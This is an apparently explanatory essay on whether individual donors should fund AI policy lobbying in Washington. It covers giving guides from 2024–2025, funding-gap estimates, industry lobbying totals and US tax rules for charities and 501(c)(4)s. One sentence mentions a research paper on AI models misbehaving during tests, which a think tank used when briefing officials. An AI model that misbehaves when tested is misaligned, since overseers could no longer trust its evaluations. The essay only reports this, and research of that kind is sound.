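# Donating to AI Policy Advocacy in Washington: The Case in the 2024–2025 Giving Guides

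## What the giving guides recommended

AI policy advocacy is work to get governments to adopt rules for AI by lobbying legislators, briefing officials or mobilising the public, as distinct from researching which rules would work best. In late 2024 and in 2025, several writers and grantmakers published guides for individual donors who wanted to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Several guides pointed donors to groups in Washington that lobby or advise the US government, but they disagreed about which groups to recommend and how strongly.

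Donors at the end of 2024 had to consider what their gifts could add to existing funding. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gives on the advice of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), and during 2024 it narrowed the range of work it would fund. Jeff Kaufman's *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* (2024) described a long-running discussion among effective altruists (people who try to give where a dollar does the most good) about how smaller donors compared with such a large funder and what they might do better. One answer was to fund work that Good Ventures had dropped, and another was to fund work that foundations find awkward to support, such as lobbying.

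Recipients of such gifts in the United States take one of three legal forms. A charity, or 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, may lobby only within limits and may not campaign in elections, and gifts to it are tax-deductible. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and do some election work, but gifts to it are not deductible as charity. A political action committee (PAC) spends money on elections. An ordinary PAC may accept gifts only up to a cap and may give to candidates, while a super PAC may accept gifts of any size but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Organisations of different forms often have related names, and money can move between them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes one 501(c)(4), Public First Action, that sends money to three PACs.

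### Mowshowitz's two lists

The longest guide came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) described what he had learned as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant, and SFF combines their estimates to divide the money. Mowshowitz (2025) explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn set up the programme largely so that he could truthfully tell people the decisions were not his; otherwise he had to wonder whether everyone he talked to was fundraising.

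Mowshowitz had first done the job in 2021, when he struggled to find good places for the money. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and nearly every applicant wanted to grow. He worked well beyond the required hours and still could not investigate all the promising ones seriously. He leaned on heuristics instead, and warned readers to assume that no group had received the attention it deserved before a large gift, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. (The list also opens with his own think tank and his own blog, under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me".)

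Each entry carries two grades. The confidence grade shows how sure he was that the group was a sensible choice. "High" means he had enough information to call it at least a good pick, and even "Low" was a positive rating, since most SFF applicants did not make the post. The funding grade estimates how much more money the group could use. "Low" means less than about $250,000 would probably fill the gap, "Medium" means up to about $2 million, and "High" means the group could make good use of more than that. He kept the same thresholds in 2025, although by then many more groups had moved into "High".

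| Group | Confidence, 2024 | Funding needed, 2024 | Confidence, 2025 | Funding needed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and CAIS Action Fund | High | High | High | High |
| Encode Justice (Encode AI from 2025) | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Center for AI Policy | High | Medium | No entry | No entry |
| Foundation for American Innovation | High | Medium | High | High |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Medium | High | High | Medium |

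The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research charity led by Dan Hendrycks, and the CAIS Action Fund is its 501(c)(4) arm. The Action Fund lobbies Congress to protect the American lead over China in AI chips, enforce export controls on them, stop people using AI to cause harm, and seek international cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz graded the two together. He credited CAIS with the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction that many leading researchers signed in 2023, and with a key role in advancing SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A year later he added that some of the group's achievements were not public and that policy would be a lot worse without it. He also told donors whose taxes would be the same either way to fund the Action Fund before the charity.

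Encode began as a network of young volunteers under Sneha Revanur, whom Mowshowitz still listed as its leader in 2025. It formally backed two California bills, SB 1047 and its successor SB 53, as a co-sponsor. It has also opposed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. Mowshowitz thought it had done a great deal on very little money and had earned the chance to hire professionals. He worried that Encode might drift towards left-wing causes, as youth organisations tend to, and end up working mostly on AI ethics and neglecting catastrophic risk. In both 2024 and 2025 he judged Encode worth the risk.

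He based his case for the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards, solely on the model bill it had drafted. He had reviewed the bill at length and found it thoughtful, though he considered its computing-power thresholds too low. He could imagine Congress doing nothing until a disaster and then passing a law in a hurry, in which case a finished draft would be useful. The group closed in 2025.

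The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the political right, differs from the other recommended groups because its staff opposed some of the rules that Mowshowitz favoured. Samuel Hammond, its chief economist in 2024, at first opposed SB 1047. Dean Ball, who joined later, was in Mowshowitz's view perhaps the bill's most important opponent. Mowshowitz recommended the foundation anyway because it could talk to Republicans in terms familiar to them, agreed with him on controlling the supply of computing power, and had been effective according to information he could not share. He advised donors who did not care for its wider pro-innovation programme to make sure their money went to the AI work.

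The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes papers for officials and meets with them. He respected its head, Peter Wildeford, but in 2024 had verified less of its impact than that of comparable groups. He raised its grade in 2025 after watching Wildeford's public work for another year. He thought money from outside the usual funders would be especially useful there, given the group's aims.

Parts of this are easy to check, such as Encode's support for a bill or the text of a model law. Other parts, notably those on the Foundation for American Innovation and on CAIS, require readers to trust one well-connected person who had seen things they had not. He explained that it is very hard to tell what is effective in policy work, so he looked for people with a record of using connections to get results. He also believed that most think tanks on most subjects are largely a waste of money.

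Mowshowitz declined to give precise rankings in 2024, and his grades were not a ranking either. He gave Encode a High and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy a Medium only because he knew more about Encode. In 2025 he named Lightcone Infrastructure, which is not a Washington group, as his "current top pick across all categories". Lightcone runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, California. He disclosed a conflict of interest, because he sat on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation and published on LessWrong himself.

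He also did not want anyone to treat the list as an instruction. He insisted that donors should pay for advocacy only where they themselves thought the policy was good and the method effective. He thought the best gifts went to people whom the donor knew and other funders did not. Widely known opportunities usually have funding already, so those that still need money may be weaker. A published guide can do little about this problem, because it makes the opportunities it lists widely known.

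### Benjamin Todd's list

Todd had been an SFF recommender in the same 2024 round as Mowshowitz and had read the same applications, so the list he published that winter is not an independent check on Mowshowitz's. Todd offered nine ideas in no particular order and said he was making no blanket recommendation. Only two concerned Washington policy groups: CAIS with its Action Fund, and a fellowship programme that Hammond ran at the Foundation for American Innovation. The others covered biosecurity, AI model testing, training schemes, think tanks outside the United States, funds that pass money on to smaller projects, and Lightcone again.

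Todd reported that SFF had just granted $1.1 million to CAIS and $1.6 million to the CAIS Action Fund. He thought both could use more, particularly because neither was receiving money from Open Philanthropy. He referred readers who wanted a quick answer to a fund at the advisory firm Longview Philanthropy or to suggestions from Open Philanthropy's staff.

### Who recommended Americans for Responsible Innovation

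Those staff suggestions included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which was missing from the policy section of both of Mowshowitz's posts. ARI, a 501(c)(4) founded in 2023, lobbies Congress on present harms from AI, national security and longer-term dangers. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Brad Carson, a former congressman and Under Secretary of Defense, as president and Eric Gastfriend as executive director. ARI has asked Congress to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and it helped organise a letter in which 260 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI rules.

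ARI does not appear in Mowshowitz's posts. In 2024 he said that an unlisted group might have asked to be left out, or he might have missed it. In 2025 he added that he silently left out groups he considered a poor use of further money and groups that his full opinion would not help. Neither post shows which of these reasons, if any, applies to ARI.

The warmest recommendation came from Nick Gabrieli, in the list that Open Philanthropy (2024) published on 2 December. Gabrieli praised ARI's highly experienced team, its choice of important and tractable issues, and its refusal of industry money. He cited the open letter on the AI Safety Institute, signed by industry leaders, universities and advocates, as an early success in working across party lines. The list's introduction is more reserved. It describes the entries as reasonably strong options, chosen in many cases because they suit individual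 donors, and says that each reflects the view of a staff member or team, not of the institution. Open Philanthropy had itself given ARI $3 million that August. Gabrieli was therefore well placed to judge ARI's work, but the grant also raises the question of how much ARI needed money from other donors.

Trevor Levin's *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (2024) offers a second, weaker endorsement of ARI. Levin worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity. When a reader asked for examples, he said he co-signed all of his colleagues' AI suggestions, which included ARI, a British think tank and a fellowship programme. He gave no reasons specific to ARI. For a quick deductible gift, he singled out Epoch, which researches trends in AI. He added that if he had been giving that year, he would probably have chosen political campaigns or PACs.

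By the following autumn, the main reservation about donating to ARI had become how much funding it already had. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Eevee (2025) asked Effective Altruism Forum users which lobbying groups could make the best use of an extra dollar. The post included notes by Tristan Williams, who had written about the closure of the Center for AI Policy. Williams thought ARI's large grants from Open Philanthropy made it "likely the safest bet", but also meant it needed money less than other groups did.

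### Michael Dickens and the preference for protest

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who publishes his reasoning each year before he donates, reviewed 28 organisations in 2024, spending an hour or two on each. He had concluded that policy work was more promising than technical research, and a rough numerical model he built after making up his mind gave the same result. He agreed with the general case for advocacy, which he also preferred to policy research. He ranked the Center for AI Policy third, but planned to give $30,000 of his $40,000 to PauseAI US, which the other guides had hardly considered. The charity organises protests for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

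His verdicts that year differ from the other guides in several ways. He would not fund two of the groups on Open Philanthropy's staff list, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, because he saw little in their output related to extinction. He generally avoided anything Open Philanthropy had supported, since he distrusted its judgement on AI policy. He liked CAIS but thought it was not short of funds, citing $9 million in past grants from Open Philanthropy. Mowshowitz had put its need for funding in the highest band, and Todd had noted that Open Philanthropy was no longer funding it. Todd's evidence is more useful here, because a new gift adds to current income and CAIS may already have spent its old grants.

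Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, planned to give another $40,000 to PauseAI US. Besides the protests, PauseAI US ran letter-writing campaigns to Congress on particular bills, which he believed nobody else was doing, and had hired a full-time lobbyist. He admitted that he preferred political advocacy to protest in the abstract, but he found advocacy harder to judge because most of the information about whether it works comes from the advocates, and he could not trust them to assess themselves honestly.

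The choice was also practical. Most of his charitable money sat in a donor-advised fund, whose contents have already earned a tax deduction and can go only to charities, so he could not give that money to a 501(c)(4). His gift to PauseAI US is therefore poor evidence that he thought less of the lobbying groups. He discussed those separately and tentatively preferred ControlAI, a group that had begun in Britain and was expanding to the United States, because it was the most open about its work and the most focused on extinction. He credited Encode with a good record, citing the two California bills and its court filing in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He did not expect ARI to struggle for money, though someone there had told him that its PAC depended on small donors because of the legal caps on gifts. He still wanted to know how cost-effective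 ARI's lobbying was, how far he agreed with its aims, and whether he should worry that it said little about its activities. By late October he had too many such questions to settle before the giving season, and he published without a verdict on any of the lobbying groups.

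## The argument that advocacy is underfunded and has leverage

Dickens could not choose among the lobbying groups, but he thought that lobbying as a whole sorely needed money. Two people from the Center for AI Policy made the same case at greater length in 2025: Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, and Tristan Williams, a colleague. In April 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum added newer figures and urged readers to move their gifts from research charities to lobbying groups. Their combined argument has five steps:

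1. AI companies will not widely adopt safety measures unless the law requires them to.
2. Congress is the body best able to require them.
3. Good proposals do not reach Congress unless advocates carry them there.
4. Advocates receive too little money.
5. An extra dollar therefore does more good in advocacy than in research.

Green-Lowe and Williams had seen funders turn down their own group, so they knew the problem firsthand but also had a stake in how readers judged it.

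### Why law, and why Congress

The April essay predicted that safety research would stay optional until a law made its findings compulsory, because an AI company that pays for a costly safeguard may fall behind competitors that do without it. Ratings from SaferAI, a non-profit that grades how AI companies manage risk, lend this some support. Its highest score in 2024 was Anthropic's 35%, while a company that combined the best practices found across the industry would have scored 59%. Even Anthropic therefore lacked measures that some competitor had adopted, though the ratings are now two years old.

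Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that law mattered most. In a 2024 reply to Dickens, he guessed that the outcome might depend on how much alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) the largest companies chose to do while AI was improving fastest. He imagined executives deciding whether to assign 10% or 20% of their AI systems to this research, and thought their goodwill towards safety advocates might determine the choice. Dickens said this had made him less certain, but he thought the argument required several strong assumptions, including that alignment is fairly easy and that executives are open to persuasion. If Alexander is right, a law could still help, but it would not be the only way to get safety measures adopted.

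Green-Lowe chose Congress because he thought no other institution could reliably overrule companies worth billions and that its decisions would last long enough to matter. Williams added that Congress has historically repealed less than one law in full per two-year term. But Congress may also be the hardest institution to influence. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries of concern. Negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

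Donors can also fund advocacy in state legislatures. The Secure AI Project promotes safety bills there, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Williams, who argued for advocacy in Congress, planned to give the project part of their own donations that year.

### Why proposals need advocates

Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staff member can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. Few will read a long report in that time, and most governance research does not comment on any particular bill. He described the value of the whole effort as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. Since one more unit of advocacy adds Q and one more unit of quality adds P, another advocate adds more than another researcher if the field has many good ideas and few advocates.

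The formula depends on Q being positive, because more advocacy for a harmful policy does more harm. The two terms are also not independent, because advocates use research to persuade. For example, the head of CeSIA, a European think tank, used a research paper on AI models misbehaving during tests in most of its presentations to officials.

The same person counted about 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7% of Congress. The news and the technology itself could have driven this growth as much as advocates did.

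### How much money advocates receive

Williams estimated in 2025 that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. The first figure came from Green-Lowe, who went through the websites and LinkedIn profiles of American groups and sorted their staff by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He did not count technical researchers.

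Green-Lowe also omitted the ten people at his own group because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. If he had counted them all as advocates, the ratio of researchers to advocates would have been about 3.1. He then allowed for researchers who lobby on the side. If each researcher spent a tenth of the working week lobbying and was half as effective as a professional, the ratio would still be close to three. Green-Lowe shared his list of names only on request, so readers cannot easily check how he classified people, and Williams thought the true ratio was closer to five.

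A lopsided ratio of researchers to advocates could still be right. Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where a crew of a thousand gains a lot from having one surveyor but a crew of two needs both people building. The comparison works if persuading Congress is the main job and research only supports it, but less well if nobody yet knows which rules would make AI safe.

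The funding estimate is rougher. Williams looked through published grants and judged, without a full calculation, that under 2% of the money went to direct advocacy. Some funders don't publish such grants, so Williams settled on a range of 1% to 15%. Someone who knew the field suggested 2.5% as a best guess. If the world spends about $800 million a year on AI safety, 2.5% is $20 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave one research group, Redwood Research, $36.6 million in 2025.

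The April essay identified three policy grants among 158 grants that Coefficient Giving had listed for 2025. A commenter named five more, each over $1 million, including one to a group called Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks. The essay's author conceded that a search for the word "policy" had missed them, but replied that all five recipients seemed to be charities. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was therefore paying for a good deal of policy work but very little lobbying, with the notable exception of its $3 million grant to ARI.

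That grant also illustrates Mowshowitz's warning that well-known opportunities have usually found funding already. ARI, the lobbying group that Open Philanthropy's staff list recommended, was among the best funded. Encode, also well known, had received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, by the time Williams wrote. So even if the field as a whole is short of money, some groups in a donation guide may not be.

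### The comparison with industry lobbying

The April essay opened with a starker contrast: the AI industry had spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000. The $310,000 figure is for the CAIS Action Fund.

The larger figure covers much more than AI. It matches the essay's $105 million total for lobbying by eleven large technology companies on all subjects. The campaign group Issue One counted $71 million for eight companies, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Meta accounted for $26.29 million of that and TikTok's owner ByteDance for $8.3 million. Nvidia and OpenAI, whose businesses depend far more directly on AI, together spent just under $8 million.

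Lobbyist counts have similar problems. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, but that total includes anyone who reported the subject once. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that most debates in Congress now have some connection to AI. Companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic has spent just over $5.1 million on lobbyists since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safety rules.

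The $310,000 is in line with what a similar group disclosed. The Center for AI Policy reported $74,165 of lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, which summarises such filings. At that rate, it would spend about $297,000 a year. It is less clear that the CAIS Action Fund spent the most. Williams described ARI's team as the biggest working on the issue, and a registration filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives shows that ARI also hired an outside lobbying firm. Neither the registration nor the April essay gives a figure for ARI's spending.

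Reported lobbying is also only part of what these groups do. Federal filings cover contact with lawmakers and officials and the preparation for it, but generally leave out appeals to the public, state campaigns and election spending. The Center for AI Policy had a target budget of $1.6 million for 2025, and the lobbying it reported that spring was less than a fifth of its average planned spending per quarter. The CAIS Action Fund received $1.6 million from SFF alone in the last grant round before 2025, about five times the lobbying it reported for 2025.

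Even an accurate estimate of the spending gap would not establish how much good an additional dollar would do. A group whose opponents spend 300 times as much may achieve nothing with twice its budget, or it may achieve a great deal if lawmakers already agree with it and need only a workable draft.

### Why large funders held back

Todd reported in early 2025 that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation, but he did not give its reasons. He guessed that groups in the categories it had dropped, including some unrelated to policy, had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic money. He estimated that these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the SFF round he had just worked on.

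Some obstacles are legal, since foundations cannot pay for election campaigns and face restrictions on giving to 501(c)(4)s. Others concern reputation. According to an earlier post by the April essay's author, Coefficient Giving had been open about being badly placed to fund politically charged advocacy. One of Longview Philanthropy's funds looks for projects whose value is easy to explain to a wide range of donors, which tends to exclude contentious ones.

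Williams came to think that most funders would consider advocacy but set a very high bar for it, partly because they feared it would backfire. Williams had initially assumed that they opposed it. Williams also thought that funders' hiring and grantmaking habits limited their support for advocacy. Major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and they preferred grants with quick, concrete results, which relationships in Congress seldom produce.

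Some critics suspect a conflict of interest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because doing so serves Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Williams doubted that profit was the motive and thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to act responsibly and considered lobbying premature. Dickens believed that Open Philanthropy avoided groups that prioritized extinction risk or opposed AI companies. One of its grantmakers replied that it had recently recommended funding Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers and was among Dickens's top five.

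Coefficient Giving provides some of the better evidence that funding gaps exist. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures gives to AI safety. But that estimate covers many kinds of work besides lobbying.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. Anthropic's staff later became the most likely source. All seven of the company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer put these pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Nobody can enforce the pledges, and much of the money may go to global health. But soon after that valuation, the company let current and former employees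 sell up to $6 billion in shares. Transformer reported in March that a stock market listing was expected within a year, which would make more money available.

The prospect affects when to give as well as where. Kaufman reasoned in December 2025 that if a great deal of money is about to reach a cause, small donors do more good by giving before it arrives. In politics, some of it had already arrived. Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The figure came from Brad Carson, who is one of the group's leaders and also ARI's president. That is two and a half times what Williams thought the whole field spent on advocacy in a year. Transformer reported that Public First Action has declined to discuss its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money was new to AI safety.

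Money for elections does not necessarily help a group that briefs congressional staff. Public First, a super PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees. It transferred nearly all of it and ended June with about $494,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had $31.5 million left.

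It is harder to establish which groups still lacked money at the end of 2026. The latest statements about particular groups are older than that:

| Group | Funding position | Who reported it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | Seeking money | Williams, 2025 |
| AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on AI and national security | Seeking money | Williams, 2025 |
| Secure AI Project | Seeking money for 2026 and 2027 | Williams, 2025 |
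| Encode | Seeking money despite a fairly large grant | Williams, 2025 |
| PauseAI US | Short of money | Dickens, April 2026 |
| ControlAI | Accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more | Dickens, April 2026 |
| Public First Action | More than $50 million on hand | Axios, April 2026 |

The evidence for a lasting funding gap is strongest for PauseAI US. Dickens, one of its donors, still thought it was short of money in 2026 but was not sure the shortage would last another year. Transformer thought groups like it were unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's staff. A donor would need newer accounts of the groups Williams described in 2025 before assuming they still needed money.

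### Advocacy against research

Even if advocates are short of money, researchers may be too, so Dickens built his numerical model to compare the two. He reasoned that a gift to alignment research matters only if it lifts total spending past the sum needed to solve the problem, just as a vote changes an election only if the other votes are tied. He guessed that solving the problem would take about $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion.

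If Dickens had been sure of both figures, his model would have given a research gift practically no value. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) models the cost of solving alignment as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. He set its quartiles at $1 billion and $1 trillion. (The median is about $32 billion, well below the guess in his main text.) When he raised the lower quartile to $10 billion, the value of extra research money fell to about zero.

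With his original inputs, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was more than a thousand times as cost-effective. Research was more cost-effective if alignment had close to even odds of success without government action. In that case, total spending is likely to end up near the amount required, so an extra donation has its best chance of making the difference. Policy also adds less, because things would go well without it about half the time.

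Dickens called his numbers made up. If the model had contradicted the choice he had already made, he would have changed the model first, and changed his beliefs only if no reasonable version of the model fit them. The factor of three therefore deserves little weight. The model is more useful for showing that the choice depends on the odds that companies solve alignment unaided. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, put the risk of extinction on the present course at 25% or more, which is consistent with those odds being above or below 50%.

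The model also treats policy as a single category, so it cannot show that lobbying beats policy research. Dickens preferred lobbying because he thought it was more neglected, and because he expected going from no rules to mediocre ones to do more good than going from mediocre rules to good ones. He admitted he did not have much of an argument. Coefficient Giving raised its technical safety grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, technical safety research had not begun to run out of worthwhile projects.

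Dickens's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the comparison between safety groups and industry. He valued research gifts less because research spending fell so far short of what was needed, while the April essay argued that lobbying gifts were worth more because safety groups spent so much less than the industry. Advocates need another reason to think that politics is closer to a turning point than alignment is. Dickens pointed to polls that showed public support for slowing AI down, and to SB 1047, which failed only because California's governor vetoed it. The bill's progress is encouraging evidence about one state, but Congress has not passed a comparable law.

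## Tax rules, lobbying limits and who can give

A donor who thinks advocacy does more good than research still has to consider the cost of giving to a lobbying group, because US tax law favours gifts to charities and limits how much charities may lobby. The law also keeps several kinds of funder away from lobbying groups, which is why both Williams and the April essay thought individual donors could be especially useful there.

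### What a charity may spend on lobbying

By default, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs all the circumstances, including the money spent and the hours staff and volunteers put in. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. It then owes tax on all its income, plus 5% of what it spent on lobbying. Managers who approved the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, may owe another 5%.

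Most charities can replace this test with a numerical one by filing a form under section 501(h) of the tax code. The law firm Venable, in *Lobbying* (2026), calls the default test vague and points out that the alternative also comes with specific definitions of lobbying. The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes each year, on a scale published in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*:

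| Charity's annual spending | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000, plus 15% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000, plus 10% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000, plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $1.6 million a year may therefore spend up to $230,000 on lobbying ($225,000 plus 5% of $100,000). The Center for AI Policy had a target budget of that size for 2025, but as a 501(c)(4) it faced no limit. A charity with the same budget that lobbied at the center's spring 2025 rate, about $297,000 a year, would have exceeded its limit by about $67,000 and owed a 25% tax on the excess, or about $17,000. The comparison is approximate because tax law and the federal disclosure rules define lobbying differently.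 A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period can also lose its tax exemption.

Once a charity spends more than $1.5 million, each further dollar raises its lobbying limit by only five cents. A charity spending $3.2 million could still legally spend $310,000 of it on lobbying, as much as the CAIS Action Fund reported for 2025. The limits are loose enough for PauseAI US, a charity, to employ a full-time lobbyist. Its letter-writing campaigns may also come under a separate limit on "grass-roots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

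Charities may not campaign in elections at all. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, even a public statement supporting a candidate breaks the rule if it is made in the charity's name. Penalties include loss of tax exemption. Charities may still run non-partisan voter registration and education.

A 501(c)(4) may support candidates as long as this is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. It may owe tax on some of the spending. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), endorsed two candidates for Congress.

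### What the lost deduction costs

The tax benefit that donors lose by giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity depends on two federal rules that took effect in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) confirms both. Donors who itemise their deductions instead of taking a standard amount can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income (their total income before most deductions). For people in the top tax bracket, each deducted dollar now saves at most 35 cents, although their tax rate is 37%.

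*Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025) explains how the cap works. The law cuts a taxpayer's itemised deductions by 2/37 of either the deductions themselves or the amount by which taxable income plus those deductions exceeds the start of the 37% bracket, whichever is smaller. When the cut applies in full, each dollar of deductions counts as 35/37 of a dollar and saves 35 cents in tax at the 37% rate. People below the top bracket are unaffected.

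The 35% cap limits what each deducted dollar is worth to top earners. It is easy to confuse with the limit on the share of income that donors can deduct, which is permanently set at 60% for cash gifts to charities. Eric Neyman, who recommends political donations to people worried about AI, thought the cap might lower that share to 35% for top earners, and asked someone to check.

The April essay gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. The first $25,000, which is 0.5% of the donor's income, is not deductible. Deducting the other $975,000 saves the donor 35% of that amount in tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. The donor could instead give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same cost. For the two gifts to do equal good, each dollar given to the 501(c)(4) must do about 1.52 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity (1,000,000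 ÷ 658,750).

In general, if a donor with income I gives G to a charity and saves tax at rate t, the gift costs G − t × (G − 0.005 × I). Dividing G by that cost gives the break-even multiple. At a 35% saving the multiple cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54, before state taxes and gifts of shares come into it. It is often much lower:

| Donor | Gift to a charity | Federal tax saved | Cost to donor | Break-even multiple |
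|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million income, itemises | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 |
| $3 million income, no other charitable gifts | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 income, already itemises, 24% bracket | $20,000 | $4,560 | $15,440 | 1.30 |
| Single, does not itemise, 22% bracket | $10,000 | $220 | $9,780 | 1.02 |

The second row is also from the April essay. The donor's $15,000 is exactly 0.5% of $3 million, so none of it is deductible and a 501(c)(4) gift costs the same. But the 0.5% floor applies to the year's total giving. If this donor had already given $15,000 to a university, the next $15,000 to an AI safety charity would save $5,250 in tax, and the break-even multiple would be 1.54.

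Most Americans do not itemise their deductions; only about 9% of tax filers did in 2022. From 2026, those who do not itemise may deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. Beyond that amount, they lose no deduction by giving to a lobbying group instead of a charity. Someone planning a large gift to charity might do better to itemise, however, since the standard deduction for a single person was $15,750 in 2025.

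Charities are more attractive to donors who hold shares that have risen in value. These donors can usually deduct the full market value of shares held long enough to qualify as long-term, and they pay no tax on the gain. The deduction is generally limited to 30% of income. According to the University of Texas' *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities*, donors also avoid capital gains tax when they give shares to a 501(c)(4), but not when they give them to a political organisation such as a PAC.

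Suppose the donor with $5 million of income holds $1 million of shares and would owe $200,000 in tax if they sold them. The shares are then worth $800,000 to the donor, and giving them to a charity costs $458,750 after the deduction. The break-even multiple rises to about 1.74 if the donor would otherwise give the shares to a 501(c)(4), and to about 2.18 if the donor would otherwise sell them and give it the cash.

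A state income tax deduction can widen the gap. If it saved another 10 cents on each dollar of the $1 million cash gift, the multiple would rise from 1.52 to 1.79. A state deduction could also give the donor of $15,000 a reason to prefer a charity.

These multiples are small compared with the differences some donors see between recipients. In December 2025, Neyman rated gifts to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress about 25 times as useful as gifts to a standard AI safety charity. But Neyman's multiple is a personal estimate, while a donor can calculate the tax saving. For a top-rate donor who thinks a lobbying group is only slightly better than a good charity, the tax saving should make the charity the better choice.

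### Money that can go only to charities

Some donors have already made this choice without realising it, by paying into a donor-advised fund. They cannot take the money back, and the charity that runs the fund makes the grants, nearly always following the donor's recommendations. These accounts held $282.9 billion in 2023. Most cannot make significant grants to 501(c)(4)s, according to the April essay, and employers' donation-matching schemes have similar restrictions.

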